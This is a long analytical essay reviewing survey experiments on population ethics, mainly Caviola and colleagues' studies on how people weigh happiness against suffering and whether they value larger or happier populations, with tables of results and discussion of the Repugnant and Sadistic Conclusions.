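The happy newcomer had the best life imaginable. When philosophers say that we are neutral about making happy people, they usually mean people with ordinary good lives, like a child who will grow up reasonably content. Someone could be neutral about all such lives and still think that a life of perfect bliss makes the world better. The experiments included only newcomers at 0 and +100, so they don't show how people rate the lives in between.

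The world participants considered was unusual because everyone already in it was neutral, neither suffering nor enjoying life, so the blissful person added was the only one with a good life. We don't know whether participants would have been as pleased to add a happy person to a world where most people were already happy, or where many were miserable and needed help.

Adding the happy person also made nobody else worse off, so a participant could think that existing people should always come first and still rate the world with the extra person as better. The results therefore help show whether people value new happy lives, but not how they weigh that value against a benefit to someone who already exists.

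Finally, participants judged only outcomes, whereas people in the magical machine pilot judged the act of pushing the button. In that pilot, the happy person was rated only 4.4, compared with 5.64 in the empty world. The gap may be due to the difference between a better outcome and a good act, or only to the odd story, which Althaus blamed. In the discussion of the *Critique*, he also warned that small changes in wording had made surprisingly large differences, and advised against drawing strong conclusions from any one such study.

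Participants in Study 2a might have thought that a blissful person would cheer up the neutral million, since nothing in the question told them to ignore effects on others. That can't explain their answers about the empty world, where there was no one to cheer up and the happy newcomer still got the highest rating of all. One commenter on the essay suggested that participants may have imagined the lone inhabitant as the start of a larger population, whose later members would have good lives. But that would also have been a reason to welcome an unhappy newcomer, and most participants clearly thought that an unhappy newcomer made the empty world worse.

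### How many people are neutral?

All the results so far are averages, so nearly half of the participants in Study 2a could have been neutral about the happy newcomer. If 47% had answered 4 (neutral) and the other 53% had answered 6, the average would still be 5.06 and the spread almost exactly what the researchers report.

The same arithmetic gives upper limits for the other worlds. At most about a third of participants could have answered 4 for the happy newcomer in the empty world, and at most about two thirds in the full one. The true shares may be much lower, and anyone can count them because Caviola and colleagues put their data online. Their statement that people don't regard new lives as neutral describes the average participant. A large minority could still regard them as neutral, or even a majority in the full world.

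A symmetrical average can likewise hide disagreement between participants. The commenter who wondered about later inhabitants also noticed in the graph of results that some participants thought even a miserable person improved the empty world, whereas almost nobody thought a happy person made it worse. Participants who think any new person improves the world could offset those who give suffering more weight than happiness, so the average would look symmetrical even though both groups' judgments were asymmetrical.

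This is one way to reconcile the experiments with the informal poll of 58 people from the same discussion. The statement, taken from Vinding's essay, was that creating a miserable life has negative value, while creating a happy one has no positive value except perhaps the good it does for others.

The commenter who ran the poll had expected at most 5% to agree and was "super surprised" by the result. Another participant in the discussion had thought it about as likely as not that between 30% and 65% would agree.

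A poll of 58 people is enough to show that 5% was far too low, because at that rate only about three would have agreed, but it is too small to give a useful estimate of the true share. If half of a random sample this size agreed, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points in either direction, and nothing suggests that these respondents were a random sample of the population.

The poll's wording adds further uncertainty because the statement makes two claims but allows only one answer. Someone who feels strongly that creating a miserable life is bad but has no firm opinion about creating a happy one may well agree with the whole statement. In Study 2b, the researchers asked different people about the happy life and the miserable life, so a strong reaction to misery couldn't affect the answers about happiness. Study 2b deserves far more weight than the poll on whether adding a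 happy person makes the world better.

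## How much happiness do people think is needed to outweigh suffering?

Real populations contain both happy and unhappy people, so anyone judging whether a population is worth having must decide how much happiness makes up for the suffering. Caviola and colleagues asked about this in three experiments (Studies 1a to 1c). They predicted that people would want more happiness than suffering because of negativity bias, the tendency for bad events to affect people more strongly than good ones (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001).

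In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. One group read that everyone there is either extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. They then stated what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive rather than negative", meaning it would be better for the world to exist than not.

On average, participants answered that 75.6% of people must be happy, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The average participant therefore thought a world of 1,000 people worth having even if 244 of them were in a state like torture.

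| Study | Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 75.6% | 3.1 to 1 |
| 1b | Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82.0% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 1b | Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72.0% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 1b | Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 64.6% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 1b | Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 61.9% | 1.6 to 1 |
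| 1c | Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy, with equal intensity | 61.8% | 1.6 to 1 |

Like the average ratings of newcomers, these averages can hide disagreement. For example, answers of 51% and 99% also average 75%, or 3 to 1.

The answers are evidence against the strict asymmetry. If new happy lives add no value, even a world of 1,000 blissful people is no better than no world at all, so no percentage would be high enough. Someone with this view would presumably have answered 100%. However, participants had no way to answer that no percentage would be enough.

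It's harder to tell why people require more happiness than suffering. Caviola and colleagues describe these as judgments of existing populations, but participants compared the imagined world with no world, so everyone in it is a possible person. The answers therefore can't show whether participants gave extra weight to all suffering or less weight to new happiness.

### Does the ratio depend on how intense the feelings are?

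Study 1b, with 356 participants, introduced the scale from −100 to +100 and varied whether the happy people were extremely or mildly happy and the unhappy people extremely or mildly unhappy. Each participant saw one of the four combinations. People asked for the largest share of happy people (82%) when happiness was mild and suffering extreme.

But intensity affected the answers far less than it would have if participants had been adding up welfare. In one version, happy people are at +1, which the scale describes as a very mild form of happiness, and suffering people are at −100. It takes 100 of these happy people to balance one suffering person, so a totalist would want just over 99% of people to be happy. In the opposite version, one person at +100 balances 100 people at −1, so a totalist would accept only about 1% of people being happy, but participants wanted 62%. Taken literally, the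 answers imply that suffering counts for about a twentieth as much as happiness in the first version and about 160 times as much in the second.

Participants may have imagined mild happiness and unhappiness as more than one point from neutral. If they had 20 points in mind, a totalist would ask for 83% and 17%. The first figure is close to participants' answer of 82%, but the second is far below their answer of 62%. Perhaps many of them mainly compared the numbers of happy and unhappy people, and felt that a world where most people are unhappy is bad even if their unhappiness is mild and everyone else is blissful.

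So these ratios can't be applied to every case. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry found in these studies to the World Happiness Report, which compares how people in different countries rate their lives, and concludes that the world's total becomes negative. We would need to know which ratio applies to those lives to trust this calculation, and Study 1b found very different ratios for different intensities.

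The researchers also predicted that people would want a larger surplus of happy people when happiness and suffering were both extreme than when both were mild. The averages were 72% for the extreme case and 65% for the mild one. The difference was statistically significant before correcting for multiple comparisons, but fell just short of significance afterward.

### Is suffering more intense, or does it matter more?

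Being tortured is probably further from neutral than falling in love. Participants in Study 1a could therefore have given equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering while still wanting three happy people for every unhappy one. Or they may have given suffering more moral weight than equally intense happiness. The numerical scale in Study 1b didn't settle which explanation is right, because someone can accept the scale and still imagine −100 as a stronger feeling than +100.

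Caviola and colleagues designed Study 1c to separate these explanations. They made both feelings mild, assuming that people can more easily imagine equal intensity when neither is extreme. They told participants that the good and bad experiences were exactly equally intense, that everyone in this world would regard an hour of one followed by an hour of the other as exactly neutral, and that slightly more of the good experience would make the whole positive. The researchers excluded four people who rejected these assumptions.

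The average answer among the remaining participants was still 61.8%, or 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. Afterwards, 83% said they had assumed the happiness and suffering were equally intense. The others split almost evenly between imagining stronger happiness and imagining stronger suffering. The result was the same when the researchers analysed only the 83%. This is fairly good evidence that differences in imagined intensity can't explain the whole asymmetry.

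Stating in Study 1c that the feelings were equal seems to have led some people to give them equal weight. The fairest comparison is with the version of Study 1b in which both feelings were mild. The average in that version was 64.6%, less than three points from the average in Study 1c, and a difference that small between two separate samples could easily be due to chance. But 37% of people answered 50% or 51% in Study 1c, compared with 20% in the Study 1b version, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

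The most common answer in Study 1c was 51%. If 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, the others must have averaged about 67%. So the 1.6 to 1 ratio reflects both a large minority who weighed happiness and suffering equally and a majority who, on average, wanted about twice as much happiness as suffering.

The majority's view can, oddly, conflict with how the people in this world judge their own lives. If everyone is happy 55% of the time, the study assumes that they all regard their lives as worth living, but someone who requires 60% would say it would be better if they had never existed. Caviola and colleagues reply that this isn't a contradiction, because a moral judgment about a life can differ from the judgment of the person living it. A strict negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, would condemn a life that was 95% happy even if the person living it was glad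 to be alive. Some participants may hold a milder version of that view, while others may not have noticed that their answer conflicts with how the people in the story see their own lives.

Study 1c may also have understated the asymmetry. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, mention that when they asked people for the net emotional value of losing $100 and gaining $100, most gave the "obvious response" of zero, although much research suggests that losses hurt more than equal gains please. Telling participants that an hour of happiness cancels an hour of suffering may likewise have made the question seem like arithmetic, with 51% as the correct answer.

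Nobody has run the same test with extreme feelings, so we don't know how much of the three-to-one ratio in Study 1a would remain if participants accepted that the bliss was as intense as the torture.

### Do people judge a population as they would a single life?

Other participants in Studies 1a and 1c imagined a world where everyone's life contains the same mixture of happy and unhappy times, and stated what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. Their averages were 75.0% in Study 1a and 60.4% in Study 1c, close to the averages of 75.6% and 61.8% for the population question. Different people answered the two questions, so the similarity can't be due to participants trying to be consistent. The studies would have detected a difference of ten percentage points, but might have missed one of three or four.

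This is surprising, because in a mixed life the person who suffers also enjoys the happiness. In the divided world, the happiness of the people in love doesn't benefit the people being tortured, so one might expect participants to demand more of it before accepting such a world. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people replace the hard question about a population with the easier question of how good the same mixture would be in one person's life, perhaps their own.

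Some results from Study 1a fit this suggestion. Participants who were less willing to relive their worst day in order to relive their happiest one tended to require more happiness. However, the correlation was only −0.11, so this willingness accounts for about 1% of the variation in answers. Women were less willing than men to make that trade and also required more happiness (78% compared with 72%). The other two studies found a difference between men and women in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. How happy participants were at the time, or in general, made no detectable difference.

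### Would people press the button?

People asked for far more happiness when the question was about creating a world themselves. In a pilot, researchers asked 172 participants to imagine that pushing a button would create a world of 10 people who generally suffer and X people who are generally happy. The median answer for how high X would have to be was 1,000, so at least half wanted 100 or more happy people for each person who suffers.

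That is equivalent to 99% of the population being happy, compared with an average of 76% in Study 1a, even though "generally suffer" sounds much milder than torture. This may be because people hold themselves responsible for suffering they cause, and so set a higher standard for creating a world than for judging it good.

But the format of the question also changed. In Study 1a, participants divided 100% between happy and unhappy people, and someone who wanted a large majority might write 75% or 80%. In the pilot, they could write any number, and 1,000 is an easy round number. Researchers would have to ask both questions in the same format to isolate the effect of pressing the button.

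Althaus anticipated this difficulty in an earlier essay, *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He proposed asking how many people in a utopia would justify creating a world in which 100 others suffer extremely. He warned that the number would depend on the exact wording, such as whether the question was about "creating" or "preserving" the world, and on the kind of suffering. Someone might demand many years of flourishing life in exchange for one minute of torture but accept a week of depression for a single good hour.

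Rozin and Royzman found even stronger resistance in an informal test with 14 college students. The students imagined a red button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In the other, it would give ten people a minute of pleasure each. All 14 refused to press it. When the researchers asked how many minutes or people would change their minds, the lowest answer for the first version was 800 minutes. For the second version, all but one student said that no number of people would be enough.

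Fourteen students are too few to show how common this reaction is. They may also have refused for reasons other than the weight they gave to pain. The button hurts someone who already exists, apparently without consent, to benefit other people, and many people think this is wrong even when it does more good than harm. The students might still have agreed that a world with the pain and the pleasure was better than one with neither. We also can't learn much from the test about new people in particular, because the button creates nobody.

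### Does the question itself push answers above 50%?

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, suggests that the surplus could arise even if people give suffering no extra weight. Participants in Studies 1a to 1c were always asked when a world becomes overall positive. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally might still think that a world is neither clearly good nor clearly bad when between 40% and 60% of its people are happy, and would therefore answer 60%.

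In comments that Reinstein quotes in a summary of the review, Bruers suggests checking this by reversing the question and asking what percentages would make the world overall *negative*. If the framing fully explains the result of Study 1c, participants should say that about 62% of people would have to be *unhappy*. If people really do give suffering extra weight, they should say the world turns negative as soon as the share of happy people falls below about 62%. An answer in between would suggest that both play a part. For example, if people said the world becomes negative when fewer than 54% are happy, the point of balance would be roughly halfway between 54% and 62%, and the true ratio about 1.4 to 1.

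Study 1b gives the objection some support. Participants wanted a clear majority to be happy even when the happiness was extreme and the unhappiness mild, although weighing the feelings by intensity should have allowed an answer far below half. We would expect this if people started from "more than half" and adjusted a little. Caviola and colleagues also report from preliminary studies that the ratio can depend heavily on how they frame the question.

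The objection is less convincing as a complete explanation of Study 1a. If it explained the whole result, the average participant would have to think that a world is neither good nor bad when anywhere from 24% to 76% of its people are in a state like torture. They seem more likely to call a world terrible if half its people are in that state. But the torture in Study 1a may also have been more intense than the happiness. Study 1c removed that difference, so it provides the best evidence that people give suffering extra moral weight. Its surplus is smaller, though, and much easier to attribute to framing, so the objection is strongest against that study.

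Research on how people judge character suggests that answers to the reversed question might not mirror the original ones. As Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* explains, Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein found that people need more evidence to decide that someone's character has improved than to decide that it has declined. If people judge worlds in the same way, a fairly small amount of suffering might be enough for them to judge a world negative. But judging a person's character is a very different task, and only asking the reversed question would show whether they do.

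### Why does the surplus disappear when one person is added?

The same paper found that adding a blissful person improved a world by about as much as adding a miserable person made it worse. This is hard to reconcile with the results for whole populations. If an empty world has zero value and each happy person adds as much as each unhappy person takes away, a world with 500 of each should come out at zero, and one more happy person should make it positive. Yet participants in Study 1b said about 720 of the 1,000 people had to be happy for the world to be positive overall when the happiness and unhappiness were both extreme.

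The conflict is smaller if we measure the effects relative to the rating of a neutral newcomer, because suffering then counts 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as happiness. That is still well below the 2.6 to 1 ratio for extreme feelings in Study 1b.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge the *state* of a whole population differently from a *change* to it. They point out that someone can consistently think that adding one happy person is as good as adding one unhappy person is bad, while also thinking that a good population needs many more happy people than unhappy ones. These views are consistent only if the value of a population isn't simply the sum of what each person adds. The suggestion also doesn't explain why suffering should count for more when people judge a state.

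Bruers's explanation would remove the conflict. If people really place the point of balance near 50%, and the wording pushed their answers higher, then their judgments of populations were symmetrical.

Another explanation is that negativity bias comes in several forms. Rozin and Royzman distinguish negative potency, in which a bad thing has more force than an equal good thing, from negativity dominance, in which a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. Potency would explain why losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, and dominance would explain why the two together still feel bad. Their favourite example of dominance is that a cockroach can ruin a delicious meal by touching it, but no food is good enough to make a plate of cockroaches appetising.

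Dominance could explain both sets of results. The populations in Studies 1a to 1c contained both happiness and suffering, so the suffering could dominate people's judgment of the whole. In the experiments on adding one person, the new person was either happy or unhappy and any existing people were neutral, so happiness and suffering were never mixed. Rozin and Royzman describe a similar pattern in research on first impressions. Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis found no negativity bias when they compared people with only good traits to people with only bad ones, whereas almost all the earlier evidence for the bias came from descriptions that mixed the two.

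This explanation fits the pattern better than a general tendency to give suffering more weight, which should also have affected the judgments of single newcomers. But the supporting evidence is about judging people's characters, and nobody has tested the explanation on populations. Researchers could test it by asking participants about adding two people at once to a neutral world, one at +100 and one at −100, after other participants had rated each newcomer separately. If the separate ratings cancelled out but people thought the pair made the world worse, that would be evidence of dominance. Neither Bruers's explanation nor the distinction between states and changes predicts that result, because adding the pair is a change and the question doesn't ask when a world becomes positive.

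## Do people want happy populations to be larger?

Adding one person hardly changes the size of a population. To find out whether people care about size itself, researchers have asked them to compare populations that differ by thousands, millions or billions of people.

In three studies in *Making People Happy or Making Happy People?*, Spears (2017) asked participants to choose between a smaller population with a higher average income and a larger one with a lower average income. On average, they cared about both size and income. When Spears raised the number of people in an option, participants became more likely to choose it, which they shouldn't have done if they were neutral about extra people with good lives. But as Caviola and colleagues point out, income isn't happiness, and we don't know how happy participants thought people at each income level would be. Someone who thinks money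 makes little difference to happiness could choose the larger population without giving up much average happiness.

In another study in the same paper, Spears asked about quality of life directly. Participants ranked six populations, with ties allowed. Each had either "10 billion" or "many more" people, all living bad, good or excellent lives. When everyone had an excellent life, 46% ranked the larger population above the smaller one, compared with 35% when everyone had a good life. When everyone had a bad life, 69% preferred the smaller population.

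A totalist would prefer more people if their lives are good or excellent, and fewer if their lives are bad. An averagist would rank the two sizes equally whatever the quality of life. Someone who holds the strict asymmetry would be indifferent to extra good or excellent lives, but would want fewer bad ones. Only 12% of participants were indifferent between sizes, so many of those who didn't favour the larger happy population must have thought the smaller one was better. If ties were equally common in every comparison, about 42% favoured the smaller population with excellent lives and 53% the smaller population with good lives. Neutrality can't explain this, because it gives people no reason to object to extra good lives.

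A critical level could explain this result. Someone who thinks a new life must be better than merely good before it improves the world would want more excellent lives and fewer good ones. But ordinary worries about overpopulation could also explain it, and some participants mentioned them in their comments. Ten billion is more people than the Earth has now, and participants had to imagine how crowded it would get with "many more".

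### One billion people or ten billion?

*The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey* used exact numbers and tried to rule out these worries. It was part of the research for a planned book by the philosopher William MacAskill on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future. In one question, 403 college-educated Americans compared two civilisations that would each last a million years, one with a billion people in every generation and the other with ten billion. People in both are equally happy, and neither has problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation.

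The average answer was 3.56 on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one billion) to 7 (strongly prefer ten billion), slightly towards the smaller civilisation. Of the participants, 125 had no preference, 74 strongly preferred the smaller civilisation and 34 strongly preferred the larger one.

This is surprising because respondents had just read a passage arguing that future lives could be so good that we should create as many as we can, as long as we don't reduce the quality of life of people who are already alive. They were lukewarm about this argument, rating their agreement at 4.28 out of 7 on average. They were keener on humanity spreading to other solar systems (4.71), but only one of the 75 who felt most strongly about it gave the reason that more people would get to exist. Most mentioned discovery or survival.

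The 74 people who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation most often said that it would have more resources (25 people) or be less crowded (22). Others mentioned overpopulation (10) or the environment (8). All of them had been told to ignore these problems. Of the 34 who strongly preferred the larger civilisation, 23 said that it would contain more happy people and 10 that it would produce more ideas and technology.

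The survey's author argued that people refusing to accept the question's assumptions couldn't fully explain the results, because so many others had no preference. A commenter replied that the same refusal could produce indifference. Someone might think ten billion happy people would be better in principle, but doubt that there would be enough for everyone, and so give a neutral answer. Another commenter suggested asking about two billion and three billion people instead. Both are well below the present population, so respondents would be less likely to think of crowding.

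### Does it matter how large the populations already are?

In Study 3a, Caviola and colleagues asked 402 people almost the same question and got a similar answer, an average of 3.71. But when they asked about much smaller civilisations, people wanted the population to be larger.

Some of the study's 789 participants compared civilisations whose members led lives "filled with bliss and joy", and others compared civilisations where everyone was unhappy. Each participant saw three pairs in random order: 1,000 people or 10,000, 1 million or 10 million, and 1 billion or 10 billion. Both civilisations in a pair would last for millions of years and have several Earth-like planets available. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions about civilisations whose members' lives were exactly neutral.

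| Civilisations compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

Ratings above 4 indicate a preference for the larger civilisation. Participants clearly preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but at the largest sizes they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation at every size, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

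A strict averagist would have answered 4 every time, because average happiness is the same in both civilisations. On average, participants didn't do this. A totalist would have preferred the larger happy civilisation each time, most strongly in the last pair, where it has nine billion more blissful people rather than 9,000 more.

Scope sensitivity is how much a judgment changes with the number of individuals affected. It is often low. In one well-known study, people offered roughly the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Caviola and colleagues concluded that their participants had *asymmetric* scope sensitivity, meaning they kept caring about the number of people when those people were suffering but lost interest in it when they were happy.

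Losing interest in numbers can't fully explain these answers, however. If people had stopped caring how many happy people there were, their answers should have settled at 4. Something made them think that ten billion was too many. On the views of the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, each extra happy life adds less value as the population grows. This likewise explains why the preference for more people weakens, but not why it reverses.

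Ratings for the neutral civilisations also fell as the numbers grew, by 1.17 points from the smallest pair to the largest, compared with 1.41 for the happy civilisations. This suggests that most of the fall had little to do with happiness. People seem to like the idea of a civilisation growing from a thousand to ten thousand and to dislike one growing from a billion to ten billion, even when the extra lives are neutral. Participants who wanted larger neutral civilisations also tended strongly to want larger happy ones (a correlation of 0.70).

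A general dislike of very large populations would also make people more averse to large unhappy ones. We can allow for it by measuring the other ratings from the neutral ones:

| Civilisations compared | Effect of happiness | Effect of unhappiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | +0.47 | −1.61 |
| 1 million or 10 million | +0.35 | −1.42 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | +0.23 | −1.16 |

Measured this way, people's aversion to larger unhappy populations no longer grows with the numbers but shrinks slightly, as does the appeal of larger happy ones. This adjustment is rough, because the unhappy ratings were already near the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall, and because the neutral ratings combine the answers of both groups. Still, it makes the growing aversion in the raw ratings weak evidence that people become more sensitive to suffering when more people suffer.

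The difference between the effects of happiness and unhappiness is much more robust. Unhappiness moved the ratings three to five times as much as happiness, and the difference was still large when the researchers controlled for ratings of neutral civilisations. However, they didn't tell participants that the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, and some may have imagined the unhappiness as more intense.

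### How large would the ideal civilisation be?

Participants also wrote down the ideal population size for the civilisation they had read about. The median answer for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. Participants may not have meant this as a limit on humanity as a whole, because the instructions didn't rule out human populations elsewhere.

The median ideal size for the unhappy civilisation was 100. This is odd, since people who think miserable lives make the world worse should presumably want none. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some participants valued the continued existence of humanity for its own sake. Participants may also have assumed that a question about the ideal size of a civilisation meant there had to be one.

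The researchers tried harder than most to stop concerns about crowding from affecting the answers. They excluded 11 people who rejected the assumptions at the start and 38 who said afterwards that they hadn't assumed there would be no problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. Still, several of the remaining participants wrote that very large civilisations could become overcrowded. Someone can sincerely accept an assumption and still feel that ten billion people is too many. So we can't tell from this study whether people would turn down billions of extra happy lives if they really believed those lives would cause no problems. The answer matters a great deal for populations of digital minds (computer systems that have subjective experience), which could be far larger.

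The study also asked participants which civilisation they would prefer, not which would be better. A participant might prefer the smaller one because it sounds like a nicer place to live, without thinking that the world would be better with fewer people.

### What if a larger population is less happy?

In Study 3a, people in the two civilisations were equally happy. In Study 3b, Caviola and colleagues gave them the same total happiness but different averages. 825 participants chose, for example, between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40, or between 4,000 at −60 and 6,000 at −40. Both options total 240,000 in the first pair and −240,000 in the second, so a totalist would have no preference.

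Participants preferred the civilisation with the better average. On a scale where 1 means a strong preference for it and 4 means no preference, their mean rating was 2.28 for the happy civilisations and 2.34 for the unhappy ones. The ratings barely changed when the numbers were in millions or billions. Only about three in ten participants could work out the totals, but the pattern was the same among those who got all the check questions right.

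A critical level can explain only half of this result. If the critical level is 20, the 4,000 people at +60 are worth 160,000 and the 6,000 at +40 are worth 120,000, so the smaller civilisation is better. But the 4,000 people at −60 are then worth −320,000 and the 6,000 at −40 are worth −360,000, so the smaller civilisation is better again, whereas participants chose the larger one.

It's harder to rule out the possibility that people give intense feelings more than proportional weight. Someone might think that a life at +60 is worth more than one and a half lives at +40, and that a life at −60 is more than one and a half times as bad as one at −40. That person could add up value like a totalist and still choose the civilisation with the better average in both cases.

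### How much happiness will people trade for numbers?

In Study 3c, 461 participants compared civilisations where one had the better average happiness and the other had the better total. Of these participants, 213 compared 1,000 people at +100 with larger but less happy populations, and 248 compared 1,000 people at −100 with larger populations in which everyone suffered less. The researchers told half to answer quickly and half to think carefully. Participants rated which civilisation would be better, with ratings below 4 favouring the better average and ratings above 4 favouring the better total.

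| Larger civilisation | Happy, quick | Happy, careful | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 people at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 people at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million people at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion people at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

On average, participants were willing to let happiness fall from +100 to +90 if there were a hundred times as many people. At +70, the average response across the two groups was close to the midpoint, although the larger population had 70 times as much total happiness. At +50, they preferred the smaller civilisation, even when the larger one had a billion people and 500,000 times as much total happiness.

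The average again doesn't show how much participants disagreed. Their answers had a standard deviation of about 2 on a seven-point scale, so some must have favoured 1,000 people in perfect bliss while others favoured 100,000 who were a little less happy.

Increasing the number of people at +50 from 100,000 to a billion raised the ratings by only about a quarter of a point. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people have a minimum acceptable average, somewhere above 50, and that no population size can make up for an average below it.

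A critical level above +50, such as +60, fits the results poorly, although it would also explain why a billion people at +50 aren't enough. Each of those lives would then make the world worse, so a billion of them should seem far worse than 100,000, but participants leaned slightly the other way. It would also conflict with the earlier finding that people don't think adding a neutral person makes the world worse.

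A simpler possibility is that average happiness was easier to judge than total happiness. The scale has ends, so anyone can tell that +90 is close to the best possible life and that +50 is only halfway there, but nobody has a feeling for whether a total of nine million units of happiness is a lot. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed people towards the average. A life halfway between neutral and the best bliss imaginable would be extremely happy by ordinary standards, but people may have seen +50 as mediocre.

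Population size mattered more in the unhappy version. As the larger population grew from 100,000 to a billion, participants became more willing to choose the 1,000 people in extreme misery instead. The researchers see this as further evidence of asymmetric scope sensitivity, but a general dislike of large populations would have the same effect, because it would count against the larger population whether its members were happy or unhappy. Participants were still, on average, close to evenly split between 1,000 people at −100 and a billion people at −50, although the second population contains half a million times as much suffering.

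### Would people accept the Repugnant Conclusion?

Study 3c resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's objection to totalism. Ten billion people at +100 have a total welfare of one trillion, so a totalist must think it would be better to have slightly more than a trillion people at +1, whose lives are barely worth living. However large and happy the first population is, enough people at +1 will have a higher total.

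Caviola and colleagues didn't ask about lives at +1, which are barely worth living. They infer that people would reject the Repugnant Conclusion. This seems likely, because participants on average preferred 1,000 blissful people to a billion at +50, even though lives at +50 are much better than lives at +1.

However, Budolfson and Spears (2022) explain in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs show nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up some other principle. The obvious alternative is to care about average happiness, and Caviola and colleagues tested how far people would follow that idea.

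### Would people add suffering to improve the average?

Averagism leads to what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people who suffer can be better than adding people who are happy. Suppose a world has 1,000 people at +100. Adding 1,000 people at +50 lowers the average to 75. Adding one person at −100 lowers it only to about 99.8. An averagist must therefore think it better to add one person with the worst imaginable life than 1,000 people with very good lives.

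Critical levels have the same problem. If the critical level is 20, adding 1,000 people at +10 makes the world worse by 10,000, whereas adding one person at −100 makes it worse by only 120.

Study 3d tested two related consequences of averagism, though it didn't offer participants this choice. Of the 482 participants, 237 compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with a civilisation of 2,000, half of them at +100 and the other half at +10, +50 or +90. The other 245 saw the same numbers with minus signs. Participants had to accept that lives above 0 are worth living and lives below 0 are not. The researchers again asked for either quick or careful answers. A low rating meant that a participant preferred the civilisation with the better average, and a high rating the one with the better total.

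| The extra 1,000 people | New average | Happy, quick | Happy, careful | Unhappy, quick | Unhappy, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At ±10 | ±55 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| At ±50 | ±75 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| At ±90 | ±95 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

On average, participants preferred the civilisation without the extra 1,000 people at +10, even though those people's lives were worth living and harmed nobody. When the extra people were at +50, the quick group still preferred the smaller civilisation, while the careful group had no clear preference. Only the careful group clearly favoured the larger civilisation, and only when the extra people were at +90.

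More disturbingly, participants thought a civilisation of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable (−100) was worse than one with 1,000 people in that state and another 1,000 at −90, a level Althaus had compared to brutal torture. The larger civilisation has nearly twice as much suffering, but its average is −95 instead of −100.

Few people were consistent averagists. Across all versions of the question, 40% gave the most strongly averagist answer when the extra people were at ±10, but only 17% did so when they were at ±90. The share giving the most strongly totalist answer rose from 7% to 16%.

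These results help rule out some explanations of the earlier ones. Someone who gives extra weight to intense feelings, but adds up value like a totalist, would still welcome any extra happy person and regret any extra suffering one. A dislike of large populations could explain why people turned down the extra happy lives, but it should have made them turn down the extra suffering lives as well. So should a dislike of inequality, since the smaller civilisation is perfectly equal in both versions. (The researchers also told participants to assume that inequality caused no problems, because the two groups lived too far apart ever to meet.)

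Caviola and colleagues suggest that here too, people may judge a population as they would a single life. A life spent entirely at −100 is worse than one spent half at −100 and half at −10, because the person benefits from the milder half. This reasoning fails for a population, since the people at −100 get no relief from the existence of others at −10. Participants may have made a similar mistake by asking which civilisation they would rather be born into.

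### Does careful thought make people care more about totals?

In both studies, participants told to think carefully gave more weight to totals. In Study 3c, their average rating was about half a point higher than the quick group's for happy populations and about a third of a point higher for unhappy ones. The differences in Study 3d were similar, though the one for unhappy populations was not statistically significant on its own.

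Reflection usually weakened participants' preference for the better average, and it left the careful group in Study 3c close to the midpoint overall. Caviola and colleagues write that reflection strengthened people's preference for the better total, but in most of the comparisons participants had no such preference to begin with. In each study, the instruction accounted for only about 2% of the variation in answers.

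There was also no group without an instruction, so we can't tell whether careful thought moved people towards totals or hurrying moved them towards averages. The careful group also read that they shouldn't follow their first reaction blindly and might end up disagreeing with it, which could have encouraged some of them to change their answer for the sake of it.

The researchers don't claim that reflection always favours totals. Study 3c showed participants the averages, but they had to multiply to get the totals. If a question made the totals easier to see, quick answers might favour totals instead. But how easy the averages were to see can't fully explain the results of Study 3d, where participants had to work out the average themselves.

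In Study 3c, women gave more weight to averages than men when answering quickly (3.52 compared with 4.23), but not when thinking carefully. The difference among quick responders may fit Spears's finding that women were less inclined than men to choose larger but less well-off populations, though Study 3d found no significant difference between men and women.

### What happens when principles and cases conflict?

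After the comparisons in Study 3d, Caviola and colleagues asked participants about the principle. One group rated how good or bad it is for new happy people to come into existence if they are less happy than the current average, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). On average, they thought it was good (4.85). The other group thought it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence, even if they suffered less than the average (3.31).

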